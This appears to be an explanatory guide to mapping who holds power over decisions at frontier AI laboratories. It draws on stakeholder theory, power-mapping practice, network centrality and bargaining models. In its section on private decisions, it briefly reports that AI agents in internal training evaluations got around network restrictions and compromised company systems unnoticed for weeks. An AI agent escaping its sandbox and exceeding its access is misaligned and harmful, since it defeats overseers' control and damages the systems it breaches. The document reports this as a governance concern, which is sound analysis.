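# Stakeholder mapping for influencing a frontier AI laboratory: who decides, who advises them, and what can change their choices

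## What a stakeholder map of an AI laboratory is

A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of such models, uses computing power to define which companies it covers. It applies to those that "trained or initiated the training" of high-compute models, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

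A stakeholder map of an AI laboratory records who can affect a given decision there, what each of them wants, how much influence each has, and who listens to whom. Advocates use it to work out whom to approach and what to ask for. The map has to start from a specific decision because the people who matter change from one decision to the next, sometimes completely.

### The decisions

A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. Someone commits the computing budget and sets a start date, usually before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. Inside the laboratory this decision looks like research planning, so research heads tend to dominate it. Safety staff may have little to examine at that stage.

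Internal use comes next, and outsiders tend to overlook it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The internal version can differ a good deal from the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 legal analysis, lists reduced safeguards, "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and permission to run code or launch training runs. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), laboratories acknowledge running tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) internally at any given time, and OpenAI has reported 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day in its research organisation. The same work warns of a process that ends with no human directing, reviewing or authorising the research.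 Well before that point, there may be no clear answer to who approved a particular use. The person to look for is probably whoever granted the agents a standing permission, perhaps months earlier.

A release decision settles whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards a model becomes available. Advocates may be acting late if they try to influence this decision, though it is a natural target because the public sees it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, some of which can make it inevitable, such as which evaluations the staff run or which incidents they class as minor. Often someone other than the chief executive makes these earlier decisions.

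Safeguards need their own entry even though they are part of a release decision. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access. An executive can approve a launch "with filters" while an engineering team decides how much the filters block. That setting can change after launch if customers complain about refusals.

People at a laboratory also decide what goes in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they require and who decides. Rewriting the framework changes the terms on which people make the other decisions. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish one, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the law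 never defines the phrase, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. Someone at the company therefore has to judge, at least initially, which edits count, and the map should include that person.

### Formal authority, informal influence and the people who have them

Formal authority is a right to decide, approve or veto that comes from a law, charter, contract or company policy. A board that can dismiss the chief executive has this kind of authority. Informal influence is the ability to change a decision without any such right. In a given week, a senior researcher whom the chief executive phones before every launch may have more effect on decisions than the board does.

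Under the test set by Rosenbacke and colleagues, a person has formal authority only if they can stop the training, the deployment or the running agent. Recommending a stop or asking for a delay doesn't count. Most people on a typical map would fail this test. The researchers also warn that a committee can exist and have no influence, and that staff may routinely bypass a binding policy. A title on an organisation chart therefore doesn't establish whether someone has formal authority or whether they have influence in practice.

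The chief executive runs the company and usually makes the final decision on a major release, within limits set by the board. Research heads choose which models to train and how to divide the computing power. Product heads decide what customers get and when, and are responsible for revenue. Safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards and write the assessments that others read before making decisions. They often have formal authority only to make recommendations, but a safety lead who refuses to endorse a launch puts the chief executive in an awkward position even if no rule requires the endorsement.

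The board of directors sits above the executives and normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive. That power is large but poorly suited to disputes over details, such as one filter on one model. A board can therefore delegate a subject such as safety to a committee of a few directors, whose powers depend on its charter. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose the board, so it can eventually prevail over it. If a laboratory belongs to a larger company, the parent company has this control.

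Other investors have the rights in their contracts, plus some informal influence because the laboratory will want more money later. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital creates pressure for speed. They cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments of that size surely put pressure on everyone who sets a schedule. But they aren't evidence that any particular investor asked for a particular release, so a map shouldn't assume that one did.

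An outside evaluator tests a laboratory's models or checks its safety claims without being part of its management. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. They may learn a great deal, and staff may listen to them, but their access does not give them a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

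Regulators have begun to ask companies to record such roles. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts five levels of responsibility in the code and lists the board's supervisory role separately from executive management.

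Someone mapping a laboratory can often learn the steps of a decision from the safety frameworks companies have published so far, but not who is responsible for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Ten got at least 50% for defining how they make go/no-go decisions on development and deployment. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, the executives responsible for particular risks, and only G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated management committee for risk. The scores grade documents, so they are weak evidence of how the companies behave.

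### Where the practice comes from

The Stanford Research Institute used the word "stakeholder" in a 1963 internal memorandum for groups whose support an organisation needs to exist. R. Edward Freeman turned the idea into a management method. Freeman (2004) recalls in *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited* that he and his colleague James Emshoff developed it in 1977 and 1978 for a one-week course for AT&T managers. It became his 1984 book *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*. He defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect whether a corporation achieves its purpose, or who is affected by that achievement. The second group is enormous when the product is a widely used AI model, so a map made for influence focuses mainly on the first.

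Freeman wrote from the viewpoint of senior managers dealing with outside groups, whereas advocates look at the managers from outside the company. An old objection to Freeman's approach also applies to advocates. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg complained that Freeman seemed to think accurate enough maps could remove uncertainty from strategy. Freeman replied that he had only wanted people to think about stakeholders systematically, but he conceded that his book was too analytical and that managers can hide behind analysis.

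Community organisers have a parallel tradition called power mapping. *Power Mapping for Advocacy*, a guide by the consultancy The Campaign Workshop, says its origins are hard to pinpoint, though organisers have used it for decades. The Midwest Academy (2015), a training institute for activists, says in its strategy chart that the decision-maker is "Always a person with a name, not an institution!" The chart also has a space for a secondary target, someone who has power over the decision-maker and whom the campaigners have power over. The Academy notes that most campaigns don't use one, but a campaign aimed at an AI laboratory probably would. A group pressing a city councillor can offer or withhold votes, but few safety advocates have comparable power over a laboratory's chief executive, so they usually have to go through someone the chief executive already listens to.

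The Forge's *Strategy Charts & Power Maps: A User Guide* (2022), by the union activist Eric Dirnbach, describes how these maps are usually drawn. The horizontal axis runs from agreement to disagreement with the campaign, the vertical axis shows influence, and arrows mark who can sway whom. Dirnbach notes that the map omits how much a group will actually do. A powerful ally may sign a petition and then turn to other business. He also asks readers to send him any research on how often groups that plan this way win their campaigns. The apparent lack of such research is a fairly large gap for a method that has been used for decades.

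Unions draw these maps before a dispute with an employer. Dirnbach lists the questions they usually ask: how the employer makes money, how it wants to grow, who makes its decisions, and which business relationships matter. The same questions apply to an AI laboratory, whose important business relationships would include those with cloud providers and chip suppliers. AI safety groups want to know who could grant a specific request, such as a delay or an extra test. An investor wants to know who answers for a risk before investing, and a regulator wants to know whom to hold responsible. Journalists need sources, and they need to compare the official account of a decision with what participants tell them.

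A laboratory could also map itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each laboratory to publish a "governance map" showing who holds each power to stop, who can override it and which body must be told of an override. This would help outsiders identify who has formal authority. It would reveal almost nothing about informal influence, since companies are unlikely to publish a list of the people their chief executive listens to.

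### One row of a map

A useful model for the layout comes from health policy. Varvasovszky and Brugha (2000) describe a study of alcohol policy in Hungary that identified almost 30 stakeholders. Their sample table has a row for each stakeholder, with columns for its involvement, its interest in the issue, its influence, its position and the issue's impact on it. Counting supporters would have been misleading, because the national alcohol institute supported a comprehensive policy but had little influence, while the association of spirit producers opposed it and had a lot.

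That layout needs changes for a laboratory map, which must name the decision, separate formal authority from influence, and give evidence and a date for every entry. The example below shows one row for an invented laboratory, with its columns listed down the page.

| Field | Entry | Evidence | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to offer all paying customers an agent that runs code unattended | Announcement of a limited trial | March 2026 |
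| Role | Head of product | Company leadership page | March 2026 |
| Formal authority | Proposes the launch; the chief executive approves it | Safety framework | January 2026 |
| Informal influence | High: past launch dates have mostly held | Press interviews with two former employees | October 2025 |
| Likely position | Wants a launch by summer; might accept a staged one | Public conference talk | February 2026 |
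| Whom they heed | The head of security; large business customers | Joint public appearances; remarks in the same talk | February 2026 |

Some entries have stronger evidence than others. A published policy supports the one on formal authority, but the last rests on a guess that people who appear together also listen to each other, and a careful mapmaker would mark it as weak. Even the formal entry could use a note on whether anyone has ever exercised the power, since Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. The row also applies only to this decision, and the same head of product may have no say over the next training run.

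The date of a stakeholder map matters because maps become outdated. Varvasovszky and Brugha call the results snapshots and warn that, in unstable settings, they quickly lose relevance if they aren't used soon. When one major player changes position, others tend to change theirs too. Varvasovszky and Brugha also warn that a stakeholder may voice support for a policy while quietly obstructing it, so a public statement in favour of caution is sometimes weak evidence of the stakeholder's position.

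### Decisions made in private

The main difficulty is that laboratories make most of these decisions in private. SB 53 does require a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The minimum contents, as listed by DLA Piper, include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions, but not who approved the release, who objected or what changed as a result.

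*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use of their models than about how they decide on releases. It also reports some researchers' suggestion that internal governance for decisions about internal use may be largely absent. A blank cell in the map is therefore hard to interpret. Someone may hold the authority without outsiders knowing who, or the company may never have given it to anyone. An advocate would sensibly look for the person in the first case and ask the company to appoint one in the second.

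Insiders can miss things too. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated panel's brief, report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. An honest employee asked in June who was controlling those agents might well have given a confident but wrong answer.

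## Methods for finding out who holds power in an organisation

The best-known methods for finding out who holds power come from studies of American cities and national elites in the 1950s and early 1960s. The researchers reached opposite conclusions, even though their job was easier than mapping an AI laboratory. City councils met in public, newspapers reported on them, and prominent citizens agreed to long interviews.

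### Offices, reputations and decisions

The positional method is the simplest. The researcher picks the institutions that matter, lists the top offices in each, and treats the people who hold them as the powerful. The sociologist C. Wright Mills used it in *The Power Elite* (1956), which covers the top posts in large American corporations, the armed forces and the federal executive. Anyone can do the same for a laboratory in an afternoon by reading its charter, leadership page and company filings, and noting who sits on more than one body.

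Holding an office does not guarantee power. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argues that people often mistake the instruments of power for power itself. If an armed sentry orders a stranger to halt, and the stranger is a soldier who would obey any sentry, the gun makes no difference. A threat also fails if its target thinks it is idle, as when a famous general ignores a president who lacks the popular support to discipline him. Similarly, a board that can dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make a credible threat to do so if everyone expects the staff to revolt. A list of offices would not show this. It would also leave out people whose roles a secretive company never announces, such as the manager who approves internal use of a new model.

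In the reputational method, researchers ask informed people who holds power. Floyd Hunter used it in *Community Power Structure* (1953), his study of Atlanta. He gathered more than 175 names of prominent people from civic groups, the chamber of commerce and similar sources, and had a panel of local judges cut the list to forty. He then interviewed many of the forty and asked whom they would choose to lead a major project for the city. The answers pointed to a small group, mostly businessmen, who settled policy informally and left others to carry out much of it.

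An advocate could ask former staff, journalists and outside evaluators whose objection would delay a launch at the laboratory, then put the same question to the people they name until the names begin to repeat. This can reveal informal influence that appears in no document. But reputations lag behind events, and people tend to overrate the leaders of their own team. A worse problem in a secretive company is that the informants may all have read the same three press articles, so ten matching answers might amount to one source. The people who know most are also likely to have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

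Robert Dahl distrusted reputation as a measure of power and traced decisions instead. For *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, he examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. In each area he worked out who had proposed what, who had objected and who had prevailed. His rough test of influence, which Bachrach and Baratz quote in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), was how often a person pushed through an important policy over opposition, vetoed someone else's policy, or started one that nobody opposed. Dahl found that the leaders were largely different in each area, with the mayor as the main exception, and that no single group ran the city.

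Hunter found concentrated power and Dahl found dispersed power. According to *Two Faces of Power*, sociologists regularly reached Hunter's conclusion and political scientists regularly reached Dahl's. Bachrach and Baratz plausibly attribute this to the two groups' assumptions and methods. Asking who leads the city in general produces a single list of names, which can look like a ruling group, while studying issues separately turns up specialists in each. Bachrach and Baratz add that a researcher who counts everyone who takes part in a decision as having some power has settled in advance that power will look widespread.

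Method can't fully explain why Hunter and Dahl reached different conclusions, because they studied different cities and Atlanta may really have had a tighter elite. But sociologists tended to find ruling cliques in the towns they studied while political scientists did not, and the choice of towns is unlikely to account for that pattern.

The choice of method could easily affect the result at a laboratory too. An advocate who asks former employees who really runs it will probably hear three or four names, while one who reconstructs how five launches were decided may list thirty participants. An advocate can't learn much about the laboratory from either number alone. It would be better to apply both methods to the same decision and closely examine the people who appear on only one list.

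Tracing decisions also requires a record of them. Testimony and press reports let outsiders reconstruct a few decisions at AI laboratories, but mostly those that ended in a public dispute. Routine approvals, which probably involve a good deal of power, leave almost no record outside the company.

### Questions that never reach a meeting

Bachrach and Baratz's deeper objection to Dahl is that some power operates before there is any decision to trace. In *Two Faces of Power* they distinguish openly taking part in a decision from sustaining the values and procedural rules that keep an issue from coming up. When this second kind of power works best, no researcher can connect it to a decision on any specific issue. Their later article calls this practice "nondecision-making", in which people limit decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

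Bachrach and Baratz take their best example from Dahl's own material. The mayor of New Haven, Richard Lee, worked with the Citizens Action Commission. Dahl observed that the commission neither started proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, and concluded that it was virtually powerless. He also remarked on Lee's skill at estimating what it would accept. Bachrach and Baratz reply that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike, which would have produced the same record of decisions.

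They also think Dahl looked in too few places. He reported that the city's leading business people mainly wanted low taxes, and that mayors found it expedient to appoint businessmen to the Board of Finance. But he did not examine the board's decisions or how they affected the schools.

A laboratory safety team's record can be ambiguous evidence of its power. If the team has reviewed twenty launches and blocked none, it might have little power, or it might have so much that product managers remove risky features before the review. If executives have accepted all its recommendations, that is just as ambiguous, because the team might recommend only what they were going to do anyway. Bachrach and Baratz similarly point out that a president who sends Congress only bills it already likes can't claim power over Congress when they all pass.

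An advocate needs evidence from before the meeting to tell these cases apart. Former product staff could say which features they dropped and whose reaction they feared, and former safety staff could say what they had stopped asking for. Comparing laboratories might also help. If several have debated limits on internal use and one apparently never has, the reason is worth finding out.

An advocate who studies only recorded decisions would find arguments about filters and launch dates. They might find nothing on whether to train the next model at all, because nobody raised that question. They would then approach the people who win the recorded arguments, when they first need someone who can get their request onto an agenda, perhaps the person who prepares the board's papers.

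*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises this idea for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in favour of existing arrangements, and for not helping anyone do empirical research. The criticism is fair, and it applies more strongly to a secretive company, where a suspicious observer can attribute any missing topic to hidden suppression. In a related defence, Dahl said that none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at a secret cabal. Bachrach and Baratz answered that domination does not require a cabal, since people may dominate without knowing it if nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

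That answer is plausible but very hard to test. A sensible rule is to record agenda power on a map only when someone can name a proposal that was dropped and the person who blocked it, or whose expected reaction led others to drop it. This rule will miss some real cases, but without it a mapmaker could credit anyone with any amount of hidden influence. Accepting the objection to Dahl doesn't require returning to Hunter's reputational approach. Stone (2006), looking back at the 1962 article, notes that it contains no defence of that approach.

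### Three explanations of one decision

Even with a good record of a decision, a mapmaker still has to explain why it came out as it did. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) draws on the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 to describe three models that analysts use, often without noticing, to explain decisions.

In Model I, the analyst assumes the government is a single rational actor, looks for a goal that would make its action a reasonable choice, and checks that goal against the details. Allison's example is a study by Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush of why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. They rejected the idea that it was probing American intentions, because a probe wouldn't have needed the expensive, highly visible intermediate-range missiles that the Soviets were installing as well as medium-range ones.

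Model II explains events as the outputs of large organisations following standard procedures, rather than as choices. If an organisation produced something today, it must already have had routines for producing that sort of thing. Model III explains events as the result of bargaining among officials who have different goals and share power. *Theories and Models of Decision Making*, a National War College syllabus, uses the phrase "stand where they sit" for officials' tendency to take positions that match their posts.

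Allison compares the analyst to someone who can see chess moves on a screen but not the players. The observer would naturally assume that one person is playing to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is playing, each moving its own pieces by routine. The moves might also result from bargaining among several players, which could explain why the black rook helps to lose a black knight, with no gain for black, but becomes the main guardian of its side of the board. Anyone watching a laboratory's releases from outside is in much the same position.

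Suppose a laboratory releases an AI model after a shorter safety test than it gave the previous one. Under Model I, the explanation is that the company wanted to beat a rival to market. An advocate would identify the company's goals and argue that a short test endangers them, perhaps because an incident would drive away business customers.

Under Model II, there may have been no such calculation. The company's launch template allows two weeks of testing for a "minor update", and someone chose that category. A letter to the chief executive about racing would not address this. The advocate should find the template, the rule for what counts as minor and the person who maintains both, then ask for a change well before the next launch.

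Under Model III, the head of product got the June date by accepting stricter access limits that the head of security wanted. The advocate needs to know who wanted what, which deadline forced the bargain, and who gave something up and might like to reopen the bargain. That last person is the obvious one to approach, and may need a good argument for the next round of bargaining rather than public pressure on the company.

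Secrecy makes some of the three models harder to apply than others. An outsider can always construct a Model I explanation from a public action and some imagination, so these explanations deserve suspicion. Model II requires evidence about the organisation's routines. Safety frameworks describe some of them, though staff may not follow the published version. Model III requires evidence about private conversations, and the participants who later describe them have a reason to exaggerate their own importance.

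Allison's three models are also less solid than their fame suggests. He called them "conceptual" and did not claim that scholars had developed satisfactory theoretical models. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of this work, the historian Barton Bernstein acknowledges the book's influence but contends that it neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. An advocate can still use the models as three lists of questions, but they don't show which explanation is right in a given case.

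### Ranking the people on the list

Someone mapping stakeholders may by this point have forty names and time to approach only five. Management textbooks suggest sorting them with a power-interest grid, which plots each person's power against their interest. The usual advice is to work closely with people who have a lot of both, keep powerful people with little interest satisfied, keep interested people with little power informed, and check on the rest occasionally.

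That advice suits a manager who wants a project to go smoothly. For an advocate, the powerful but uninterested group is probably the most promising, because it may contain a director who could delay a launch but hasn't thought about it. "Interest" here means attention, not support, so the grid needs a separate mark for which side each person is on. It also doesn't show who listens to whom. In a secretive company, an advocate can only guess at each person's power and interest. For example, a director who says nothing in public may look uninterested while asking hard questions at every meeting.

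In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published a finer classification based on three attributes. *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) revisits it. Power is the ability to get the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't. A claim has legitimacy if people see it as proper, and urgency if it is both time-sensitive and very important to whoever makes it. The more of these attributes managers perceive in a stakeholder, the higher the priority they give it. The combinations give seven classes, shown here with invented laboratory examples.

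| Class | Attributes | Possible example at a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A chip supplier that could delay deliveries but has no quarrel with the company |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | A university ethics group whose advice the company respects |
| Demanding | Urgency | A protester whom managers regard as having no proper claim |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | The board in an ordinary month |
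| Dangerous | Power, urgency | A thief who threatens to publish stolen model files tomorrow |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Users whom a model is harming and who can't force a change |
| Definitive | All three | A regulator with legal powers and an open investigation |

Many safety advocates probably fall in the dependent class at best, since they have so little power over a laboratory. The obvious way for them to gain priority is to win the support of someone who has more power, such as a large customer or a regulator. Some later scholars argue that urgency should not be used to decide who counts as a stakeholder. This seems right, since a decision can affect people even when their claims are not urgent, but urgency does help explain which requests managers answer first.

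Managers rank stakeholders in their heads, so an outsider can only infer the ranking from hints such as which letters get a reply and how fast. These hints can mislead, because a polite reply within a day may come from a communications team whose job is to keep the writer away from the managers.

### Network maps

An advocate who can't reach the decision-maker needs to know the ties between people, which none of these rankings records. Net-Map, an interview method for drawing those ties, came out of work on water management in Ghana. *Net Map Manual* (Schiffer, 2007) sets out four questions: who is involved, how they are linked, how influential they are, and what their goals are.

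The interviewer first defines the issue, then lays out a large sheet of paper. The interviewee names everyone who can influence that issue, whether or not they have a formal role in it, and the interviewer writes each name on a card. Coloured arrows between the cards then show the links. In one study the colours stood for formal command, funding, advice and information. Schiffer recommends using no more than five kinds of link and defining each very specifically, since otherwise everyone ends up connected to everyone. She also suggests starting with the rarest kind of link, to keep the sheet readable.

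Then the interviewee puts each actor on a tower of small pieces, as tall as the interviewee likes. The height stands for influence over this issue, not general importance. For example, a president outranks a district chief executive, but the district official will often have more effect on a project in the district. Finally, the interviewee marks which goals each actor supports.

The follow-up questions are perhaps the most valuable part. The interviewer asks where the person with the tallest tower gets their influence, what happens when two people with equally tall towers disagree, and why someone with many links has no tower. Schiffer advises allowing one to two hours per interview and stopping when a varied set of interviewees adds nothing new.

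The method suits a laboratory fairly well because it shows formal command and informal advice on one sheet, in different colours. But the sheet shows only participants' perceptions of the links and of each actor's influence, according to the methods guide *Net-Map* (2024). For a secretive company, the participants will mostly be former employees, who know the links as they stood when they left, and perhaps only those around their own team. A current employee could draw a better map but might break a confidentiality agreement.

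With the links on paper, some simple mathematics can pick out people whom titles hide. Degree centrality is the number of ties a person has. Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For a person $v$ it is

$$B(v)=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where the sum runs over every pair of other people $s$ and $t$, counting each pair once. $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between the two, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. If two routes are equally short and $v$ is on one of them, $v$ gets half a point.

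In a hypothetical laboratory, the chief executive, the head of product and the head of finance all talk to one another, as do the safety lead, the evaluations lead and the head of security. The two groups have no direct contact, but a chief of staff, who has no authority to approve anything, talks to both the chief executive and the safety lead.

The chief of staff has only two ties, as few as anyone in the network, but has the highest betweenness. The three people in the first group can reach the three in the second only through the chief of staff, which makes nine pairs and a score of 9. The chief executive scores 8, because the heads of product and finance can reach the four people outside their group only through the chief executive. By symmetry, the safety lead also scores 8. The other four people score 0, because nobody needs to go through them to reach anyone else.

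In practice, every message between the business side and the safety side goes through the chief of staff, who can pass it on intact, late or much softened. An advocate might reasonably ask the chief of staff to get a two-page memo to the chief executive unsummarised, but asking them to stop a launch would be pointless.

Suppose the mapmaker missed one tie, and the head of product and the evaluations lead in fact talk every week. Adding that tie cuts the chief of staff's score from 9 to 2. Only the chief executive and the safety lead still depend entirely on the chief of staff to reach each other, which adds one point. Two other pairs have an equally short route through the new tie, so they add half a point each. The remaining pairs no longer need the chief of staff.

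| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Degree with the extra tie | Betweenness with the extra tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Chief executive | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Safety lead | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Head of product | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Evaluations lead | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Head of finance | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Head of security | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When some ties are missing from the data, a person's degree (their number of ties) barely changes, but betweenness (how often they lie on the shortest path between two others) can change enough to reorder the whole list. This is a serious weakness in studying a secretive company, because outsiders will certainly miss ties, and not at random. They can see joint papers and conference panels but not private messages or regular lunches. Betweenness also treats all ties alike, so a chief of staff who only books meetings gets the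 same score as one with the same ties who drafts the chief executive's decisions.

A cautious mapmaker would add plausible missing ties one at a time and recompute the scores after each one. If adding one weekly conversation drops the chief of staff from first place to fifth, the original score justifies asking another former employee about the role, but not yet building a campaign around it.

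## Formal models that predict a decision from positions and influence

Network scores can show who stands between two groups, but they don't predict what a company will decide. Political scientists have built formal models for that, and the simplest give each actor three numbers. The position $x$ is the outcome the actor argues for, on a scale from 0 to 100. The influence $c$ is how much the actor could sway the others at full effort. The salience $s$ is the share of that influence the actor will use on this decision. The actor's weight in the decision is $c$ times $s$.

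A hypothetical laboratory has a new model ready. Positions on its release range from 0 (release it now) to 100 (hold it until it meets every safeguard).

| Actor | Position $x$ | Influence $c$ | Salience $s$ | Weight $cs$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Product head | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Safety head | 80 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Board committee | 70 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
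| Investor | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

One prediction is the weighted mean:

$$\frac{\sum csx}{\sum cs}=\frac{70.9}{2.27}\approx 31.2$$

Another is the weighted median. We find it by adding the actors' weights in order of position until the total passes 1.135, half of their combined weight of 2.27. The product head has a weight of 0.5, the investor raises the total to 0.7, and the chief executive raises it to 1.6. The median is therefore the chief executive's position, 20.

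### The bargaining behind each formula

The weighted mean suits a group that negotiates until everyone can accept the deal. It is the point that minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances from the actors' positions. Squaring makes one very unhappy actor count for more than several mildly unhappy ones, so everyone gets some concession.

A more formal argument for the weighted mean is that it approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction in game theory, if actors mind large losses disproportionately. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no deal. The political scientist Christopher Achen showed this link, as Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén report in *Evidence with insight* (2006).

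The weighted median suits a contest in which a majority, counted by weight, can impose its choice. If someone at the laboratory proposes 30 instead of 20, the chief executive, product head and investor all prefer 20, and their combined weight of 1.6 beats the other side's 0.67. If someone proposes 10, the chief executive, safety head and committee prefer 20, and their combined weight of 1.57 beats 0.7. No proposal can beat the chief executive's position of 20. The safety head gets no concession, and asking for 100 would not have changed the result.

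### Whom to approach under each rule

An advocate who wants a more cautious release might consider persuading the board committee, which already favours caution, to give the decision much more attention, raising its salience from 0.3 to 0.9. Another option is to persuade the chief executive to move from a position of 20 to 40.

The table compares these under both formulas and under a third rule, in which the committee vetoes anything below 60.

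| Change | Weighted mean | Weighted median | With the committee's veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 20 | At least 60 |
| Committee's salience rises to 0.9 | 38.7 | 20 | At least 60 |
| Chief executive moves to 40 | 39.2 | 40 | At least 60 |

Whom to approach depends on the decision rule. Under the mean, the two approaches gain almost the same amount, so the advocate should choose the easier one. That is probably the committee, which has to find time but doesn't have to change its mind. Under the median, extra attention from the committee gains nothing, so only the chief executive is worth approaching. Under the veto, neither change moves the minimum, so the advocate should instead discuss with the committee whether its threshold should be 60 or 70.

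The veto column is based on the assumption that the committee will use its power. A committee that gives the launch a third of its attention may let something below 60 through because nobody read the papers in time. Raising the launch's salience to the committee could then matter a great deal, but the formula leaves out this effect. The same caution applies to any formal veto, including the one that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds.

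Real decisions often mix the rules. In *A Network Model of Decision Making Applied to the European Union*, Naurin and Thomson describe an influence stage, with many informal contacts, followed by a decision stage in which the people with formal power vote or combine their positions in some other way. People without formal power may take part in the first stage, so someone missing from the table could move the chief executive's position from 20 to 40.

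### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model

Neither formula describes how anyone changes position. The best-known model that tries to is Bueno de Mesquita's. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes his original version and a more complicated successor. The original uses the same three inputs and considers the actors in pairs. Each actor, A, decides whether to challenge another, B, to adopt A's position.

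If A challenges, B resists with a probability equal to B's salience, $s_B$, and otherwise gives in. If B resists, A wins with probability $P$, which depends on the relative power of the two sides, including the third parties they expect to support them. The expected value of a challenge is

$$s_B\,[P\,U_{\text{win}}+(1-P)\,U_{\text{lose}}]+(1-s_B)\,U_{\text{win}}$$

where each $U$ is how much A values that result. If A does nothing, the situation stays the same with probability $Q$, which Bueno de Mesquita sets at 0.5 when he has no better estimate. Otherwise B drifts towards the weighted median, which may help or hurt A. The value of doing nothing is

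$$Q\,U_{\text{same}}+(1-Q)\,[T\,U_{\text{better}}+(1-T)\,U_{\text{worse}}]$$

where $T$ is the chance that the drift helps. It equals 1 if A and B are on opposite sides of the median.

Suppose the product head is considering whether to challenge the board committee and would win 60% of open fights. Score a win as 1, a loss as 0, no change as 0.5 and a helpful drift as 0.9. With the committee's salience at 0.3, a challenge is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7, or 0.88. The two are on opposite sides of the median, so doing nothing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.70, and the product head challenges. If the committee's salience rises to 0.9, a challenge is worth only 0.64, even at the same odds in a fight. That is less than doing nothing, so the product head doesn't challenge. In this model, attention deters challenges, an effect the median formula leaves out.

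Each side also estimates how the other sees the same choice, so every pair needs four calculations. Positions shift as actors make deals or give way to threats, but neither the deals nor the concessions are binding. Actors drop a deal when they see something better, as Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004) explain in *Bargaining in the European Union*.

The newer model adds a fourth input, resolve, which runs from 0 for someone who will accept no compromise to 100 for someone who will accept any agreement. Actors don't know whether a rival prefers coercion to compromise, or whether the rival will fight back if coerced. They start by giving each possibility a 50% chance and revise it as they see what others do. With five actors, each round contains 20 games, because the computer solves every pair in both directions. An actor's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it receives,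 and the forecast comes from the weighted mean of all the credible proposals. The rounds stop when the actors' total payoff is expected to fall. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that some of these rules are arbitrary and that alternatives may be just as sensible.

### The European Union tests

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, contains the largest public comparison of such models. Its contributors applied competing models to 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. Schneider, Finke and Bailer, in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, later tested further models on the same data.

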